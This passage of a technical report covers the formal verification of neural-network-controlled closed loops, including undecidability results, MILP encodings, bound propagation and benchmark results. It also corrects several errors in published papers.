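The published network does this, according to a check made for this report. Its first unit is ReLU(3x − 4), and its output is 2 − z₁ − z₂. We can complete it with

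z₁ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 4)) and z₂ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 1)).

| Input x | z₁ | z₂ | Output | ⌊x⌋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x < 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ x < 1.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 ≤ x < 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At x = 1.5 the network returns 1.5 instead of 1, but the simulation never produces that input. This depends on the tape not using all ten digits. If it did, 10r could be 2 or any of a series of values approaching 2 from below, such as 1.999, and no continuous function could round them all down correctly.

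The version in which the environment performs the calculations doesn't need a network for rounding, because a transition relation may have separate pieces, such as "0 ≤ x ≤ 0.3 and y = 0, or 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.3 and y = 1, or 2 ≤ x ≤ 2.3 and y = 2". The theorem of Akintunde and colleagues therefore still holds, although their claim about the whole range is wrong.

### The proof with a recurrent network

Hosseini and colleagues put the Turing machine in the agent's memory instead. Their system has one recurrent agent that sees the full state, and the environment copies each action into its own state. The formula is ◇(a₁ > c), where a₁ is the first coordinate of the action and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

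The proof relies on the fact that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) constructed a network of fewer than 100,000 units that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. Their *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992) reduced this to about 1,000 units, and the 1995 journal version to 886. Their units replace negative values with 0, as ReLU does, but also replace values above 1 with 1, leaving values in between unchanged.

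*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) shows how to convert such a network to ReLU. The clipping function equals ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), so two ReLU units can replace each original unit. For every Turing machine, this gives a ReLU network with two particular units whose difference is 1 at the step when the machine halts, if it halts, and 0 at every other step. If we let a₁ be this difference and set c = ½, the system satisfies the formula exactly when the machine halts.

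Hosseini and colleagues cite a different result from the same paper, Theorem 8, which is about networks that assign probabilities to strings. No algorithm can determine, for every such network and threshold, whether some string has a probability above the threshold. In the proof, every string has a probability below 0.12 if the Turing machine never halts, and some string has a probability of at least 0.25 if it does. These probabilities are products of exponential terms, one for each symbol, so they don't correspond to an action coordinate crossing a threshold. Hosseini and colleagues' conclusion is correct, but it follows from the result about the two units, Corollary 5 in the paper by Chen and colleagues.

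Bollig proves, without simulating a Turing machine, that it is undecidable whether any input sequence drives a recurrent ReLU network's output to a threshold. He starts from probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and move between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter they read. No algorithm can determine, for every such automaton, whether some string leads to an accepting state with probability at least ½. A recurrent ReLU network can store the probability of each state in its hidden state and update these probabilities as it reads each letter, so an algorithm for the network problem would also solve the automaton problem. In a closed loop, a non-deterministic environment could supply the letters, so the difficulty also arises for "always" properties that must hold whatever the environment does.

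### What remains provable

Although the problem is undecidable, a search can refute any false "always φ" property. It checks for violations within one step, then two, and so on. Each check is decidable, so the search eventually finds a violation if one exists, but otherwise it never ends. No procedure can confirm every true "always φ" property, because running it alongside this search would decide the problem.

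We also can't calculate in advance when to stop searching. If we could compute, from a system's size, a number of steps within which any violation must appear, then one bounded check of that length would settle the unbounded question, which is undecidable. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result about strings. No computable function of a network's size bounds the length of its most probable string, even among networks whose string probabilities add up to 1.

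Even the result for bounded formulas holds only if every state has a successor, a condition Hosseini and colleagues don't state. Suppose a system simulates a Turing machine and has no next state once the machine halts. Only infinite paths count, so if the machine halts, the system has no paths and satisfies every formula, even the impossible 1 ≤ 0. If the machine runs forever, the system has a path and fails that formula. Deciding whether the system satisfies 1 ≤ 0, which has no temporal operators, would then solve the halting problem.

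On a physical computer, every number has finitely many digits, so a simulated system has finitely many states and every question about it is decidable in principle. This helps little in practice because there can be far too many states to check. The Cart Pole system with 32 hidden numbers and four physical ones has 2¹¹⁵² possible states if each number takes 32 bits, which is a 347-digit number.

Undecidability rules out a single algorithm that works for all systems, but a proof for a particular system may still be possible. For example, if both carts are within 0.4 of their targets, they are within 0.3 after the next step, whatever the wind does. They start within 0.4, so they stay within 0.4 forever. So the difference e₂ − e₁ never exceeds 0.8, which proves the requirement □(e₂ − e₁ ≤ 1) for every path. Hosseini and colleagues automated the search for arguments of this kind and proved an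 unbounded "always" property for a trained Cart Pole policy within seconds. On other systems, the search must be allowed to return Unknown.

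## Unrolling a fixed number of steps and solving exactly

To check a bounded formula exactly, we write out the constraints for every step it covers and use a solver to determine whether any run violates the formula. Most automatic methods for closed loops still work over a fixed number of steps, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) states that their performance falls rapidly as that number grows. The rate of decline depends on how we write the constraints.

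### A ReLU as four inequalities

Besides linear constraints and whole-number variables, a MILP usually includes a linear quantity to maximize or minimize. The big-M method uses a whole-number variable δ to record whether a ReLU unit is on (δ = 1) or off (δ = 0). Suppose the unit's input z always lies between two constants l and u, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u. Then four inequalities make y equal to ReLU(z):

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

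If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then rules out a negative z. If δ = 0, y ≤ uδ becomes y ≤ 0. Since y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, and y ≥ z then rules out a positive z. In a footnote, Hosseini and colleagues replace the last two inequalities with the equation y = δz, which describes the same function but isn't linear because it multiplies two variables.

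The constants must be large enough to switch off the inequality that shouldn't apply. If a cart can be 0.4 from its target and we set u = 0.3, the constraints exclude every run that starts at 0.4, so a supposed proof could miss a collision in one of them.

### Why the constants should be tight

Constants that are too large slow the solver down but never cause a wrong verdict. Solvers often use branch-and-bound, which *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) describes as narrowing the gap between the best solution found so far and a bound on what any solution could achieve. To compute the bound, the solver lets every δ take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its solutions include all those of the original problem. If the bound doesn't settle the question, the solver picks a unit, sets its δ to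 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and continues with both.

For example, suppose we want to prove that the first cart is at most 0.5 to the right of its target after one step. Its policy has two ReLU units, p = ReLU(e) and n = ReLU(−e), and its next distance is

e′ = e − 0.5p + 0.5n + w.

The true maximum of e′ is 0.3. With the constants −0.4 and 0.4, the relaxed problem also gives 0.3, so the solver finishes without branching. The constants −10 and 10 are just as valid, but they allow n = 4.8 in the relaxed problem when e = 0.4, where the correct value is 0. The upper bound on e′ rises to 2.7, which is too loose for the proof, so the solver has to branch. The bound is then 0.3 with unit n off and 0.1 with it on, and the proof takes three relaxed problems instead of one.

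When a unit has several inputs, even the best constants leave the big-M relaxation somewhat loose. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the correct output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow 0.25. Other formulations are tighter, but big-M remains popular because it is simple, according to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026). It needs only one binary variable and a few inequalities per unit. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that big-M's weak relaxation often makes solvers converge slowly.

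### Chaining the steps

For several steps, we make one copy of the constraints per step and use the state at the end of each copy as the start of the next. For the first cart over t steps, the constraints are

−0.4 ≤ e⁽⁰⁾ ≤ 0.4

and, for every k from 0 to t − 1,

p⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(e⁽ᵏ⁾),  n⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(−e⁽ᵏ⁾),

e⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = e⁽ᵏ⁾ − 0.5p⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.5n⁽ᵏ⁾ + w⁽ᵏ⁾,  −0.1 ≤ w⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ 0.1,

where each ReLU stands for its four inequalities. Every solution is a possible run of the cart, and every run is a solution. For an agent with partial observation, each copy also contains the observation function, and the network's constraints use only its output.

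Next we add the negation of the property. To check ◯◯(e ≤ 0.2), we add e⁽²⁾ > 0.2. One solution has the cart starting at 0.4, with two gusts of 0.1 taking it to 0.3 and then 0.25. This solution is a counterexample to the property. To check ◯◯(e ≤ 0.3), we add e⁽²⁾ > 0.3. No solution exists, which proves the property for every starting position and every sequence of gusts.

Because MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities, Hosseini and colleagues maximize the quantity and compare the maximum with the limit. Here the maximum of e⁽²⁾ is 0.25, so the property holds. If a violation involves several strict inequalities at once, we can require each to hold with a margin of at least s and maximize s. A violation exists exactly when the maximum s is positive.

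The method is exact in theory, but solvers calculate with rounded numbers. Gurobi, the solver behind all the tools in this section, by default counts a constraint as satisfied if the error is at most 10⁻⁶. Replaying a counterexample would expose such an error, but when the solver reports that no solution exists, there is no counterexample to replay.

### Memory: unrolling or recursion

A recurrent agent's action depends on all its observations so far. RNSVerify, a 2019 tool by Akintunde and colleagues, handles this by unrolling the recurrent network into a feed-forward network that takes the whole sequence of observations as input and has one layer per step. The early layers must carry information about later observations forward to the steps that use it. The tool can multiply every observation by its weights at the start and carry the results, or carry the raw observations and apply the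 weights at the step that uses them. In both cases, the units that carry these values must pass them on unchanged, since a ReLU would turn negative values into zero.

The tool builds a new unrolled network for each action. Over eight actions, it encodes networks of lengths one to eight, which apply the recurrent layer 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 times, whereas a real run applies it eight times. The waiting observations add more variables. In the published problem sizes for a pendulum agent with 16 recurrent units, the number of variables grows with the cube of the number of steps. With weights applied at the start, the count rises from 273 for one step to 2,494 for four and 11,130 for eight. Applying them on demand reduces the eight-step count to 4,970, because each waiting observation then takes two numbers, the pendulum's angle and speed, instead of 16.

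The pendulum starts upright or leaning slightly to the right, and the property requires that after n steps it leans no more than ε to the left. With ε = π/10 and eight steps, the solver took 693 seconds with weights applied at the start and 0.7 seconds with weights applied on demand. In one counterexample, for three steps and ε = π/70, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the agent pushes it to the left at every step.

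Hosseini and Lomuscio removed the repetition in 2023 by making the hidden state a set of variables in the program. Each step's copy takes the hidden state from the copy before it, so the program doesn't have to carry earlier observations forward or repeat any calculation. Hosseini and Lomuscio call the approach recursive because the program for t steps is the program for t − 1 steps plus one more copy. Hosseini and colleagues extended it to several agents under the name recursive MILP (RMILP), and proved that t steps need at most t + 1 times as many variables as the constraints for a single step. The solver's running time can still grow exponentially, because every copy adds on-or-off choices. Over ten steps, the larger Cart Pole policy adds 320 of these choices, not counting any for the physics.

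### Several successors: one program or many

Wind that can take any value in a range requires only one more real variable per step, as in the cart's constraints above. Separate outcomes, such as sliding left or right on ice, require more choices. Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of encoding these outcomes in their tool VENMAS, which checks bounded CTL properties of memoryless agents.

The monolithic encoding puts all outcomes into one program. If the wind takes only the values −0.1, 0 and 0.1, each step gets three binary variables:

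δ₁ = 1 ⇒ e′ = 0.5e − 0.1

δ₂ = 1 ⇒ e′ = 0.5e

δ₃ = 1 ⇒ e′ = 0.5e + 0.1

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ = 1

Exactly one gust applies, and the solver chooses which. The constraints for later steps refer only to e′, so one copy of them is enough for all three gusts. This works when we want to find a single bad run, as with bounded safety.

The compositional encoding creates a separate program for each sequence of outcomes. With three gusts and k steps there are 3ᵏ sequences, but each program contains only one gust per step. The search can stop as soon as one program has a solution, and several processors can work on different programs in parallel. VENMAS also discards a program without solving it if the limits on its variables rule out a violation. For example, it discards a program in which a quantity must lie between −116 and −112 if a violation requires that quantity to be at least −100.

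| Encoding | What it writes out | Growth over k steps with b outcomes each |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling (RNSVerify) | A new feed-forward network for each action, in a deterministic environment | Variables grow with k³ |
| Recursive (RMILP) | One copy of the system per step, linked by the hidden state | Variables grow in proportion to k |
| Monolithic (VENMAS) | All outcomes of every step in one program | For bounded safety, size grows in proportion to k × b |
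| Compositional (VENMAS) | One program for each sequence of outcomes | For bounded safety, up to bᵏ programs, each growing in proportion to k |

### A trap in the word "or"

All these encodings can check a single inequality at a fixed step. For a longer formula, checking each part separately and combining the verdicts works for "and" but not for "or", since different paths may satisfy different parts.

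Suppose a delivery robot leaves its depot. If the road is clear, it reaches the customer after one step. If there is a traffic jam, it waits for one step and reaches the customer after two. In either case it then drives to its garage and stays there.

| Path | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | depot | customer | garage | garage |
| Traffic jam | depot | jam | customer | garage |

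The robot visits the customer within two steps on both paths, so the requirement holds. Since the robot never starts at the customer, the requirement means "at the customer after one step, or at the customer after two steps". The path with the jam violates the first option and the path with the clear road violates the second, so checking each option separately returns False both times.

No rule for combining the two verdicts can fix this, because the same pair of verdicts can occur whether the requirement holds or fails. If the jam lasts two steps instead of one, both checks still return False, but the requirement now fails because the delayed robot arrives after three steps.

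Lemma 3 of the paper by Hosseini and colleagues, on combining decidable formulas, contains this error. Their two algorithms for bounded formulas also take only one inequality at one step as input, so an implementer has to combine the results. Combining verdicts on the parts of an "or" can produce a false alarm, as with the robot, and reversing a verdict to handle "not" can produce a false proof. Suppose φ is "the carts collide at step 2", and the carts collide on some paths but not on others. The check of φ returns False, and reversing that verdict would certify that no path has a collision at step 2.

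Searching for a violation of the whole formula at once avoids this problem. For the robot, a violation is a path on which it is away from the customer at steps 0, 1 and 2, so we put all three conditions in one program. The clear-road path fails the condition for step 1 and the jam path fails the one for step 2, so the program has no solution and the requirement holds. With the longer jam, the solver finds the delayed path, which is a violation.

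The same procedure works for every bounded formula:

1. Negate the formula and move each "not" inward until it applies only to single inequalities. On a path, "not next φ" means the same as "next, not φ", so this is always possible.
2. Turn each inequality into a constraint on the copy of the system for its step.
3. Where the formula has "and", include the constraints for both parts. Where it has "or", add a binary variable that selects which part must hold.
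4. Ask the solver for the largest margin s by which all the strict inequalities can hold.

The result is a single finite MILP, so the decidability theorem holds without Lemma 3. The earlier tools also worked this way. RNSVerify checks a bounded "until" by adding conditions one at a time to the same chain of steps, and VENMAS negates the whole specification before encoding it.

### Slippery ice and aircraft

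Akintunde et al. (2022) tested the monolithic and compositional encodings on Frozen Lake and VerticalCAS, with a one-hour limit for each check.

Their Frozen Lake is a 3 × 3 grid of tiles. The agent starts in one corner, its goal is in the opposite corner, and the other two corners are holes. Its network has two layers of 32 ReLU units. VENMAS proved that the agent never falls into a hole within ten steps, however it slides. It also found that no number of steps up to ten guarantees that the agent will be on the goal tile. An example policy in the article shows how both results can hold. On the tile directly above a hole, the agent walks up, so it can slip sideways but never down. On the starting tile it walks down, and the ice may push it against the left edge every time, leaving it where it began.

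In VerticalCAS, an aircraft is descending toward an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it, 25 seconds before they meet horizontally. The property requires that after k seconds the intruder is more than 100 feet above or more than 100 feet below. Because this "or" must hold on all paths, checking "above" and "below" separately could give a false alarm. VENMAS instead looks for a path where the vertical distance is between −100 and 100 feet.

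If the aircraft is initially descending at 19.5 feet per second, it stays outside the unsafe zone at each of the ten seconds checked. At 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a path that enters the zone. The system advises a climb every second, but the pilot responds as gently as the model allows, accelerating upward at g/4. After three seconds the aircraft has stopped descending, but the intruder is only 97.7 feet below. With the same starting position and advice, an acceleration of g/3 would have left 109.8 feet between them. The property still fails, because it must hold for every pilot response the model allows.

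| Check | Monolithic | Compositional, one process | Compositional, eight processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: no hole within 8 steps | 3,476 s | 10.3 s | 10.3 s |
| Frozen Lake: no hole within 10 steps | over 1 hour | 111 s | 113 s |
| VerticalCAS: 19.5 ft/s, after 10 s | 0.48 s | 170 s | 172 s |
| VerticalCAS: 39.5 ft/s, after 10 s | 1,302 s | 1,855 s | 1,109 s |
| VerticalCAS: 43.5 ft/s, after 10 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

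The compositional encoding was over 300 times faster for eight steps of Frozen Lake, and the monolithic one was over 300 times faster for the gentlest descent. The difference comes from how tightly each encoding could limit its variables. The Frozen Lake model has one variable per tile, which is 1 if the agent is there and 0 otherwise. From the central tile, an agent that walks down may reach the tile below, to the left or to the right. The monolithic encoding has to cover all three outcomes, so it lets each of those tiles' variables range from 0 to 1. These limits also allow impossible states, such as an agent on all three tiles at once, and they get looser with every step. The compositional encoding follows one outcome at a time from a single starting tile, so the agent's exact position is always known.

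In VerticalCAS, the three possible accelerations lead to similar heights, so the limits stay tight even when one program covers all of them. The compositional encoding therefore gains little precision by treating tens of thousands of sequences separately. In both tasks, VENMAS often discarded every compositional program before solving it, so there was nothing to solve in parallel. Using eight processes helped only in difficult cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts, where it cut the time roughly in half.

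Results from an earlier version of the tool support this explanation. In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues ran the same VerticalCAS encounter and found that the compositional encoding with parallel processes was fastest overall. For the descent at 19.5 feet per second, the monolithic check of the fourth second did not finish in two hours, while the parallel one took 40 seconds. The monolithic program had 14,542 constraints and the largest compositional one had 13,930, so size can't explain the gap. The later version computes tighter limits for all variables and leaves out any of the nine advisory networks that those limits rule out. It completed the same monolithic check in 0.14 seconds, more than 50,000 times faster. A newer computer and solver may have contributed, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gain.

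## Propagating bounds to make exact solving cheaper

A MILP solver runs faster when its variables have tight bounds, which bound propagation can compute with little computation. Hosseini and colleagues extended it to closed loops as bound propagation through time (BPT). Sometimes BPT proves a property by itself in a fraction of a second. When it doesn't, its bounds can still make the exact problem smaller.

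### Intervals, one step after another

BPT starts with an interval for each coordinate of the environment's state and each number in the agents' memory. Two rules then give an interval for every quantity in the next step:

- A weighted sum is largest when the terms with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits. It is smallest in the opposite case.
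- A ReLU unit whose input lies between l and u has an output between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), because the function never decreases.

BPT adds the wind to the sum as one more interval. The intervals for the new state and memory form a box, and BPT repeats the calculation from that box.

Each box over-approximates the set of joint states the system can reach at that step. If the property holds everywhere in the final box, BPT returns True. Otherwise it returns Unknown, so it cannot refute a property.

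The published algorithm has an error in its final check. To test whether c·x ≤ d throughout the box, it evaluates c·x at only two corners, where the coordinates are all at their lower limits or all at their upper limits. This is enough if no two weights in c have opposite signs, as when the property concerns a single coordinate such as an angle. Suppose instead we require e₂ − e₁ ≤ 0.5 for the two carts at the start, when both distances lie between −0.4 and 0.4. The difference is 0 at both corners, so the test passes, although the carts can start with e₂ = 0.4 and e₁ = −0.4, a difference of 0.8. A correct test uses the upper limit of each coordinate with a positive weight and the lower limit of each coordinate with a negative one.

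### A network whose output is always zero

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate BPT with a small recurrent network. At each step it receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

z⁽ᵗ⁾ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾).

The output z is also the network's memory, and it starts at 0. The task is to prove that z is at most 2 after two steps and after three. For the first step, BPT calculates as follows:

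1. x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so y₁ lies between 0 and 1.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does y₂.
3. y₁ − y₂ lies between −2 and 1, so z⁽¹⁾ lies between 0 and 1.

In the second step, y₁ − y₂ can again increase z by as much as 1, so the upper limit on z rises to 2, and in the third step it rises to 3. BPT proves the property after two steps and returns Unknown after three.

In fact, z always stays at 0. The inputs are never negative, so y₂ = x₁ + x₂. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁. Otherwise y₁ = 0, and y₁ − y₂ = −x₁ − x₂. Neither expression is ever positive, so nothing is added to the memory.

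The upper limit of 1 comes from combining y₁ = 1, which requires x₂ = 1, with y₂ = 0, which requires x₂ = 0. BPT allows this impossible combination because it stores only the two intervals and not the inputs they share. The memory then carries the excess into the next step, where the same mistake adds another 1. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) describes the same accumulation in recurrent networks generally, especially when many units have input intervals that cross zero.

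### The link between state and action

The carts have no memory, but plain intervals lose something similar in their closed loop. The first cart starts with e between −0.4 and 0.4, so its action −0.5e lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The next distance is the old distance plus the action plus the wind, and the interval rules add the three limits:

0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7.

This total assumes that a cart 0.4 to the right of its target moves another 0.2 to the right. The real cart moves left from there, so its distance is at most 0.3. In general, if the current radius is r, meaning e lies between −r and r, intervals give 1.5r + 0.1 for the next radius, while the exact value is 0.5r + 0.1. After ten steps, the interval bound is about 34.4 and the exact radius is just over 0.2. BPT can't prove that the carts keep their required gap for even one step, because the bound on e₂ − e₁ is 1.4 and the requirement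 allows at most 1.

Linear bound propagation, which BPT can use in place of plain intervals, keeps part of this link. Instead of two numbers, it gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound that are linear expressions in the inputs. For a ReLU unit with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the bounds are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any slope from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the function's values at l and u.

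We can apply this to the cart's two units, p = ReLU(e) and n = ReLU(−e). The next distance is e − 0.5p + 0.5n + w, so an upper bound on it needs a lower bound on p and an upper bound on n. These are p ≥ αe and n ≤ 0.2 − 0.5e. Substituting them, and setting the wind to 0.1, gives

e′ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)e + 0.2.

The terms in e now partly cancel before we substitute any numbers. At e = 0.4, the bound is 0.5 if α = 0 and 0.3 if α = 1, so it is exact with the right slope. The lower bound works the same way.

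| Method | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.825 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Exact radius | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

The best slope depends on the network and the property, so a method called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) report in *Closing the Loop* that the resulting bounds are about as good as those from solving a relaxed linear program.

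Linear bounds also help with the recurrent network above, but they aren't exact. They give y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at most 0.5, so the limits on z after one, two and three steps are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. This is enough to prove z ≤ 2 after three steps, where intervals failed. But the limit still grows by 0.5 per step, so the proof fails at five steps.

### Boxes between steps

Even with exact bounds for a single step, rebuilding a box after each one discards relations between coordinates. Suppose the same gust always hits both carts. After one step each cart is within 0.3 of its target, so the box allows e₂ − e₁ to reach 0.6. If we keep the gust as a variable, it cancels:

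(0.5e₂ + w) − (0.5e₁ + w) = 0.5(e₂ − e₁).

The difference started at no more than 0.8 and halves at every step, so it is now at most 0.4. After ten steps it is below 0.001, while the boxes still allow a difference of 0.4.

A verifier can preserve such relations by treating all the steps as one large network and expressing every bound in terms of the initial state and all the gusts. This takes more computation because each step adds variables to the expressions. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, uses boxes by default and switches to bounds over the whole run where a check fails.

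### Removing binary variables before solving

BPT's bounds can also simplify the exact MILP by removing the binary variable for any ReLU unit they show to be always on or always off. Only unstable units, whose input intervals include both positive and negative numbers, still need one. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting, although the procedure they describe doesn't split anything. Removing these variables doesn't change the answer, because BPT's intervals contain every value a unit can receive.

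In the small recurrent network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the unit y₂ is always on. Over three steps, this cuts the number of binary variables from nine to six and the number of on-or-off combinations from 512 to 64. The exact solver then proves that z ≤ 2 after three steps, which BPT with intervals could not prove.

Tighter bounds can remove more binary variables. Suppose the first cart starts between 0.25 and 0.4 to the right of its target. Both its units are stable in the first step because e is positive. Linear bounds place the cart between 0.025 and 0.3 to the right after that step, so both units are stable in the second step too. The solver needs binary variables only in the third step, where e lies between −0.0875 and 0.25. Plain intervals give a range of −0.05 to 0.375 after the first step, so both units are unstable from the second step. Of the six binary variables over three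 steps, two remain with linear bounds and four with intervals. If the cart can start on either side of its target, neither method removes any binary variables.

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) applied the same idea to a different pair of carts, connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four memory units approximates the carts' physics, and a second network with eight memory units controls them. Computing the fifth state takes four passes through these 12 units, or 48 evaluations, but linear bounds left only nine unstable units, so an exact description of the reachable states needed only nine binary variables.

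Zhang and Xu's method can also limit the number of binary variables in advance. The linear bounds on an unstable ReLU form a triangle of area −lu/2, which includes points that are not on the ReLU's graph. The method encodes the units with the largest triangles exactly, up to the limit, and uses the linear bounds for the rest. In the cart example, a unit with inputs from −0.4 to 0.4 has a triangle of area 0.08, and one with inputs from −0.0875 to 0.25 has a triangle of area about 0.011, so the first would be encoded exactly before the second. Raising the limit never enlarges the computed set, and a high enough limit makes it exact. However, their system has no wind, and the results apply to the network that imitates the carts, not to the carts' original equations.

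### The Lunar Lander experiment

Hosseini and colleagues measured the benefit of BPT and adaptive splitting on their Lunar Lander task. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units, so a ten-step check involves 640 recurrent ReLU evaluations, plus those in the physics. The property ◯ᵗ(|θ| < ε) requires the craft to tilt by less than ε after t steps. They checked it for t from 1 to 10, with ε set to π/30, π/20 and π/10 (6, 9 and 18 degrees).

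The experiments compared three methods: the unrolling in RNSVerify, recursive MILP (RMILP) alone, and a combined method that tries BPT first and uses RMILP with adaptive splitting if BPT fails. Each check had a 10,000-second time limit. The ranges below cover the three angle limits.

| Steps | RNSVerify | RMILP alone | Combined method | RMILP time ÷ combined time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195–211 s | 12.5–19.6 s | 0.1 s | over 80 |
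| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s | 1.5–1.6 |
| 8 | over 10,000 s | 336–394 s | 193–287 s | 1.4–1.7 |
| 9 | over 10,000 s | 767–947 s | 235–476 s | 2.0–3.3 |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s | 3.5–4.1 |

BPT alone settled seven of the 30 checks: all six for one and two steps, and the three-step check with the strictest limit, π/30. The three-step result is puzzling because a box that keeps the angle within π/30 also keeps it within π/20 and π/10, yet the checks for those two looser limits went on to the MILP solver and took about 14 seconds each. Hosseini and colleagues don't explain this. BPT alone settled no checks in their other three tasks.

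In the published times, adaptive splitting was 1.3 to 1.7 times faster than pure RMILP from four to eight steps, and about four times faster at ten. These figures don't support the paper's claim that it is faster by "around an order of magnitude" for larger numbers of steps. It was far faster than RMILP on the shortest checks, because BPT finished the proof before the solver had to start. At five steps, it was also about 150 to 170 times faster than RNSVerify, mostly because RMILP itself is much faster than unrolling.

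The advantage grew between eight and ten steps, so it might reach a factor of ten on longer runs. But the combined method's running time also rose by a factor of 8 to 11 between five and ten steps. Hosseini and colleagues don't report how many binary variables BPT removed at each length, and those counts would help show whether the gain is likely to last.

### Newer tools for closed loops

Reachability tools compute a set that contains every state the loop can reach at each step, then compare it with the unsafe states or the goal. ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools, includes a category for loops controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest edition of that category. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition, after converting the problems' continuous dynamics into discrete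 steps.

CLIPPER combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It encloses each non-linear part of the physics between linear bounds and propagates these through the controller and physics together. If the result is too loose, it splits the problem in two, either by fixing whether a ReLU unit is on or off or by dividing the range of one state coordinate at some step. Many of these calculations can run in parallel on a graphics processor. With the same number of pieces, dividing ranges in the middle of a run produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than dividing only the initial states.

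CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that held and computed reachable sets for the four problems whose specifications were false, for a total of 10 results out of 12. The next best tool, CORA, produced eight. OvertPoly, which encodes the whole loop as a MILP, supported only four of the problems, mainly because it requires ReLU controllers.

| Problem | State coordinates | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly (MILP) | CORA |
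|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 12 s | 60.4 s |
| Oscillator (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 562 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 3,941 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | unsupported | inconclusive |

CORA was faster on the unicycle. Akinwande and colleagues suggest this is because its sets can rotate with the vehicle. CLIPPER returns boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and a rotated set needs a larger box. No tool solved the quadrotor problem.

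These times aren't directly comparable with the Lunar Lander results. The ARCH-COMP controllers have no memory and receive the full state, so the tools don't have to track a hidden state from step to step. Still, the speed-up over OvertPoly suggests that bound propagation with selective splitting could replace more of the MILP solver's work in an MN-MAS too. Lin and Hong apply a similar refinement to recurrent networks outside a closed loop. They limit the number of cases by splitting zero-crossing intervals only at the time steps that matter most to the property.

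Users can also choose how much to refine the bounds. By default, the verifier α,β-CROWN uses branch-and-bound to tighten the bounds on the next state for up to 360 seconds, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Setting the maximum number of iterations to one skips this refinement and quickly returns the plain linear bounds.

How loose the bounds are also depends on the policy, so another approach is to train a policy that is easy to verify. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, computed linear bounds on the closed loop during every round of training and penalized large boxes. They trained two unicycle policies with different weights on this penalty. The policies steered almost identically, but the one trained with the larger weight had much tighter bounds.

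In another test, their unicycle reached its goal in 24 steps and the boxes avoided both obstacles, so the quickly computed bounds were enough for a proof. A simpler policy, whose action was a weighted sum of the state, also avoided the obstacles in every sampled run, but its boxes overlapped one obstacle, so the same method could not prove it safe. Chaudhury and colleagues obtained a similar proof over 20 steps for a quadrotor model with six state coordinates. The penalty encourages tight bounds and safe behavior but does not guarantee them, so each trained policy still needs a final check.

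## The unbounded future: loops that refute and invariants that prove

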